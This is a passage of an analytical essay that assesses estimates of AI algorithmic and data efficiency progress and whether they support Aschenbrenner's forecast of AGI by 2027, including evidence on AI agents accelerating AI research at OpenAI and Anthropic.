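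Most published estimates don't account for this. In the benchmark study behind the estimate of sixfold progress a year, Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. They describe the alternative, in which algorithms change how much a model gains from extra compute, but leave testing it to later work. The 2024 study of language models could not separate the effect of scale from the effect of time, because scale increased over time.

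### How far to trust the extrapolation

Anson Ho, first author of both those studies, accepts that scale dependence matters, but in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) he warns against relying too heavily on one paper. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so an estimate for 2023 extends the fitted line by about five orders of magnitude. How strongly the gains depend on scale might change over that range.

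The total gain of 3,360 times is only a rough estimate because it depends heavily on the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. In the paper's sensitivity test, making that gap 25% smaller or larger, while still matching the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times. That range includes Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. LSTMs might also scale better than the experiments suggest, since researchers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers but have published very little on tuning large LSTMs. The conclusion that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust, as it held under every variation of the exponents that the team tried.

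A separate objection is that better algorithms might stop helping if compute did stop growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past algorithms favoured large training runs. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, after which further improvements add nothing until the lab gets more compute.

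But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. A lab has little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed budget when next year's budget will be several times larger. If compute stalled, researchers could look for improvements to small runs, as some academic groups already do. This is plausible, so the 13-month doubling time at fixed compute may be too pessimistic as a forecast. But nobody knows how many such improvements exist, and researchers with small budgets have always had good reason to look for them.

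### Better data

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses the Gundlach results to estimate that the core learning algorithm has improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes up to a factor of 3 to mixture of experts, less than 1.5 to a handful of smaller changes, and another 2 to newer tricks that the Gundlach paper did not test. He also excludes methods that let models handle longer inputs, which he considers important but cannot quantify.

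Thirty percent a year is 0.11 OOM, less than a quarter of Aschenbrenner's rate. Byrnes checks this rate against nanochat's saving over GPT-2. He splits the factor of 100 that cheaper hardware does not explain into factors of 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for software that uses the chips better, and 8 for better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible. The large factor for data is still reasonable, because GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational text, and the comparison uses tests of reasoning and knowledge.

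Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data is the main source of the gains. His best example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having nearly the same architecture. He attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. But Qwen3's dataset was also much larger, which means more training compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better data. Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and he proposes settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

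A year later, Patel and Han ran something close to it in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained combinations of them from scratch. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, a set of web text selected for usefulness by a trained classifier. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

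At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over six years, or 1.51 a year, and the newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 a year. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But their compute figures suggest a lot of overlap. If the gains were independent, changing both together would have cut compute by a factor of 44 (12.0 × 3.7), but the actual reduction was only about 15-fold, or a factor of 1.57 a year. The split between data and models is therefore less certain than the separate figures suggest.

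The combined rate is about 0.2 OOM a year, well below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. Scale could explain some of the shortfall, since these runs used about 400 times less compute than the estimate he cites for GPT-2. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design kept large runs from failing as models grew and labs spread the work across more chips, and was never meant to save operations in small runs. That benefit does not show up in runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

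The data gains, however, may shrink at scale. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from careful selection, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. So the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is poor evidence about frontier models. It is also weak evidence about data that labs buy from experts or generate with other models, because the collections in the experiment are mostly different selections from the same web crawl.

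The explanations based on scale and on data fit different measurements. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate comes from how well models predict ordinary text. Training on synthetic exam questions probably does little to improve that, so scale dependence is the more natural explanation. The higher, more recent estimates come from benchmarks, where targeted data can help a lot. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho finds it hard to believe that the differences in their algorithms could explain a gain that large, and he thinks better data accounts for much of it. He is not fully convinced, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

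### Evidence from 809 released models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It treats each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as the result of training compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to the model. The release-period effect captures progress that all developers share, whether it comes from algorithms or from data.

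Between the first period and the last, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain was about 0.54 orders of magnitude a year, close to Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.5.

The match is weaker in the details. All of the gain came between the first and middle periods and none between the middle and last, which is a jump rather than a steady trend. Among the ten major developers alone, the estimated gain was only about 2.2 times, not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The study also found no significant change over time in how much models gain from extra compute. This is some evidence against strong scale dependence in this period, but it does not contradict the Gundlach results, because the large changes in scaling behaviour came earlier.

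At the frontier, compute grew much more than shared progress did. Mertens and colleagues compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from the last. They attribute 77% of Llama's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. Between the two models, compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude, while shared progress contributed 0.9 orders of magnitude. The score rose less than compute growth alone would have raised it, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model.

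The comparison exaggerates the growth in compute. OpenAI released GPT-4 during the first period, and by the estimates Aschenbrenner cites, it used 10 to 50 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Starting from GPT-4 instead of Llama 2 70B would reduce the increase to between 100- and 500-fold. The figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outsider's guess. However, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such guesses, and compute still dominated. Even 2 OOMs of compute is more than twice the shared gain, so compute probably contributed most, but by a smaller margin than the paper reports.

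Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed to score 15% on the same test, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. Developers' own techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to this fall. Those techniques include better data and learning from larger models, so the study does not isolate the gain from algorithms in the narrow sense.

The study leaves out reasoning models because the compute used to train and run them is missing from its data. Adding the ten excluded models made frontier progress less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The omission matters more for recent progress. Anson Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains come from running old ideas at larger scale. He thinks better data is the more likely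 cause. Another candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for its successes. Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the last two years came from it. Its effect is hard to separate from that of better data, because a lab needs both the training method and a large supply of suitable problems. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, but there is no clean measurement of this.

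Whether a saving comes from data or from algorithms may not matter to a forecaster, since both add to effective compute. Anson Ho counts both as "software progress" for this reason. But the source of the saving affects how long the gains can last. Better filtering of the same web pages must eventually stop helping, whereas labs can keep commissioning new problems and expert answers for as long as they can pay for them. Millidge estimated in 2025 that two of the largest suppliers of this data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI labs.

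## Whether the trend supports AGI by 2027

The table below puts five published rates of efficiency improvement into Aschenbrenner's four-year sum. In every row, compute grows by 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), the amount he thought "very likely". The last column shows how long a gain of 5 OOMs, his best guess, would take if compute kept growing by 0.5 OOM a year.

| Source of the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency over four years | Total with compute | Years to gain 5 OOMs |
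|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 2.1× | 1.3 OOMs | 3.3 OOMs | 6.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7× (8.4-month halving) | 1.7 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs | 5.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 3.2× | 2.0 OOMs | 4.0 OOMs | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 3.1 OOMs | 5.1 OOMs | 3.9 |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | 10× | 4.0 OOMs | 6.0 OOMs | 3.3 |

The highest total is about 500 times the lowest, but all five fall within Aschenbrenner's range of 3 to 6 OOMs. Only the top two rates produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he put at 4.5 to 6 OOMs. If compute contributes 2 OOMs, efficiency must improve at least 4.2-fold a year for the total to reach 4.5 OOMs.

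The gap between the rates is smaller when they are converted to dates. Aschenbrenner's four years run to the end of 2027, so they start at the end of 2023. Counting from then, a gain of 5 OOMs would arrive in spring 2027 at the fastest rate and in early 2030 at the slowest.

Adding the 2.1-fold rate to compute growth would count some gains twice, because most of that rate is the Transformer's growing lead over older designs, which the compute figure already includes. The 10-fold rate overlaps with the gains from unhobbling.

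### Running out of easy gains

Researchers can find each improvement only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the removal of duplicate text from web data and the Chinchilla correction as examples of easy gains that labs have already used up. Aschenbrenner replies that labs are spending more and more on looking for new ones.

In the same paper, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research institute, gives figures that help to test this reply. He estimates that research staff at the leading labs have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. His central estimate, based mainly on the cost of running models, is that efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has therefore roughly doubled efficiency. If staff growth fell to 20% a year and that ratio held, efficiency gains would eventually fall to a little over 20% a year, or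 less than 0.1 orders of magnitude.

The trend seems to depend on a workforce that more than doubles every year, which can't last. But the slowdown Aschenbrenner expects from the early 2030s would come too late to affect a forecast for 2027. AI agents may also make up for slower hiring. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent's day isn't worth a researcher's day on every task, so agent-workdays can't be added directly to the headcount.

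### From effective compute to human-level work

Even if effective compute grows as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, it may not produce a system that can do a researcher's job. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare two months after the essay, disputes that GPT-4 was as smart as a good high-schooler. If it were, he argues, it would already be doing many of the jobs that high-schoolers can do. GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, the best model scored 43% in July 2024, while people averaged 84%. Models also invented facts, and a research agent that relied on facts it had invented would soon produce useless work.

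Kannegieter concluded that language models cannot reason, but later AI achievements have weakened that part of his case. Those listed in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), include proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force, and finding and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

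His point about feedback has held up better. AlphaGo, Aschenbrenner's precedent, could learn from its own games because each one ended in a clear win or loss. Most work doesn't produce such a clear result. A computer can check a formal proof or test a security patch, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. Success on tasks that a computer can check is therefore weaker evidence that AI can do work such as choosing research directions.

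The comparison with schoolchildren also leaves out learning. A preschooler can pick up new skills every day and may eventually become an AI researcher, but GPT-2 could not decide what it needed to learn, find the material and train itself. The comparison is hard to refute, because Aschenbrenner can attribute almost any failure to "hobbling" that engineers have yet to remove.

Aschenbrenner's main reply is that past predictions about deep learning have failed. When the MATH benchmark came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of its problems, and the researchers who built it thought that larger models alone would not be enough. Within about a year, the best score was 50%. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam before 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later. Kannegieter answers that this history is selective, because problems such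 as hallucination persisted throughout.

The record is good evidence against confident claims that models will never do a particular task, but it doesn't show how many OOMs separate GPT-4 from an AI researcher. In an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner offers an argument that doesn't need this number. He says people should spread their uncertainty over how many OOMs AGI requires, rather than evenly over years. Since he expects more than 10 OOMs of growth this decade and much slower growth afterwards, he puts the most likely date for AGI within the decade.

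This is his better argument, because it doesn't rely on the comparison with children. But it assumes that the effective compute needed for AGI probably lies within the next several orders of magnitude, and it supports AGI "later this decade" more strongly than AGI by 2027. Genewein and colleagues also leave open how effective compute translates into ability. If each equal step in ability takes another tenfold increase in compute, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress.

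### Compute for experiments

Aschenbrenner then argues that millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At his usual rate of half an order of magnitude a year, that means efficiency would grow by at least 5 orders of magnitude in a year. A decade of progress at 2.1-fold a year would be 3.2 orders of magnitude.

But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and automating their work does not create more compute. The best evidence on how much this matters is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace.

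*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs.

Training compute is only part of what a lab uses, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Some of the acceleration would then come from the extra compute. He uses a simple formula in which L is research labour, human or AI, and C is compute for research and development:

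software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%. The exact share depends on how much Anthropic expanded its compute for experiments.

The same formula is surprisingly favourable to Aschenbrenner. With compute fixed, a tenfold speed-up requires about 66 times as much labour (10^(1/0.55)), and millions of automated researchers would provide far more than that. But the formula assumes that labour can keep replacing compute at the same rate, however scarce compute becomes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that estimates of how well labour can replace compute range from fairly well to not at all. If labour can't replace compute, extra researchers would mostly wait for their experiments to run.

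METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### The forecast in December 2026

No lab has shown that it has AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense, but AI now does a substantial part of an AI researcher's job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents at the company completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

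Kahn reports that in OpenAI's data from August, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still required at least one human intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning. OpenAI's target for an "automated AI researcher" is March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's date. But the writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and finds it plausible that Anthropic's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

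The forecast could therefore still come true, and it looks much better than most critics expected in 2024. It could also prove wrong if AI can't do the hardest parts of the job, such as choosing what to work on, which the published success rates barely measure.

Training compute seems to be roughly on Aschenbrenner's trend. In mid-2025, outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3 about a third of an OOM above the trend and recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic below it. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this was because OpenAI could get more from extra post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. One speculative estimate puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released about three years after GPT-4, at 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be roughly 1.7 OOMs more than GPT-4, slightly above what 0.5 OOM a year implies. None of these figures comes from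 the labs themselves.

The efficiency half of the sum is harder to check, but it can be roughly estimated by multiplying the published efficiency gains since GPT-4. Cautious values are 1.5x for better optimisers, 2x for mixture of experts and 1.2x for better data, for a total of 3.6x. The most optimistic values give about 11x. Over the 27 months from GPT-4's release to June 2025, that is 0.25 to 0.46 OOM a year. The true rate could be higher, because this estimate excludes gains that labs kept secret. It could also be lower, because the gains overlap and many new optimisers that do well in small tests are never shown to work in large runs.

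### Why fast progress does not confirm the rate

Rapid progress since 2024 does not prove that Aschenbrenner was right about algorithms, because observers see only the combined result of compute, efficiency and post-training. Suppose models improve as much in a year as 1.5 OOMs of extra compute would have improved them. Each of the three could have contributed 0.5 OOM, or efficiency could have contributed only 0.2, with 0.5 from compute and 0.8 from post-training.

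Research on time horizons leaves wide uncertainty about how much AI progress comes from software and how much from compute. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software, with a range of 31% to 71%, and the rest to compute. If compute grew by 0.5 OOMs a year, that range implies that software contributed between 0.2 and 1.2 OOMs a year, some of which would come from post-training.

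METR's evidence from Anthropic has the same limitation. It makes faster growth in training compute an unlikely explanation for the acceleration, but the published part does not give a separate rate for pre-training efficiency. Revenue is even less informative, because customers pay for useful products whether the improvement came from a better algorithm or a larger cluster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026.

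Lab records could settle much of this. A lab could train models of several sizes with its 2023 and 2026 recipes, without post-training, and compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same performance.

### How forecasters use the figure now

Others have adopted Aschenbrenner's way of adding up progress. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. This matches the sum of Aschenbrenner's two trend rates.

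Genewein and colleagues call the result conservative, though their factor of 3 is a little higher than the central estimates of 1.7 and 2.5 in the image studies they cite. Using 2.5 gives 9.4-fold growth a year, so rounding down nearly covers the difference. Using the newer estimate of 6 gives 22.5-fold growth. They acknowledge that the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Genewein and colleagues also use the product to answer a different question from Aschenbrenner's. He wanted to know how good the best model would be, while they estimate how much AI the world could run. Ten years at 10-fold a year would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, enough to run 10 billion copies of today's AI for every copy running now, which is more copies than there are people. Even if investment stopped growing, they expect the compute cost of a fixed workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that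 rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, an estimate that does not assume AGI.

The rate of efficiency progress matters most for whether AI research could keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, this requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough and to become cheaper to run quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Acceleration sustains itself in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

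For the acceleration to continue in the model, efficiency has to grow faster than research effort, which means by more than about 2.4 times a year. Of the disputed estimates, Aschenbrenner's 3.2 is above this threshold, the 2.7 from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study is just above it, and 2.1 is below it. However, these estimates are for training, while the model needs the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so even a rate well above 2.4 would not guarantee that the acceleration continued.
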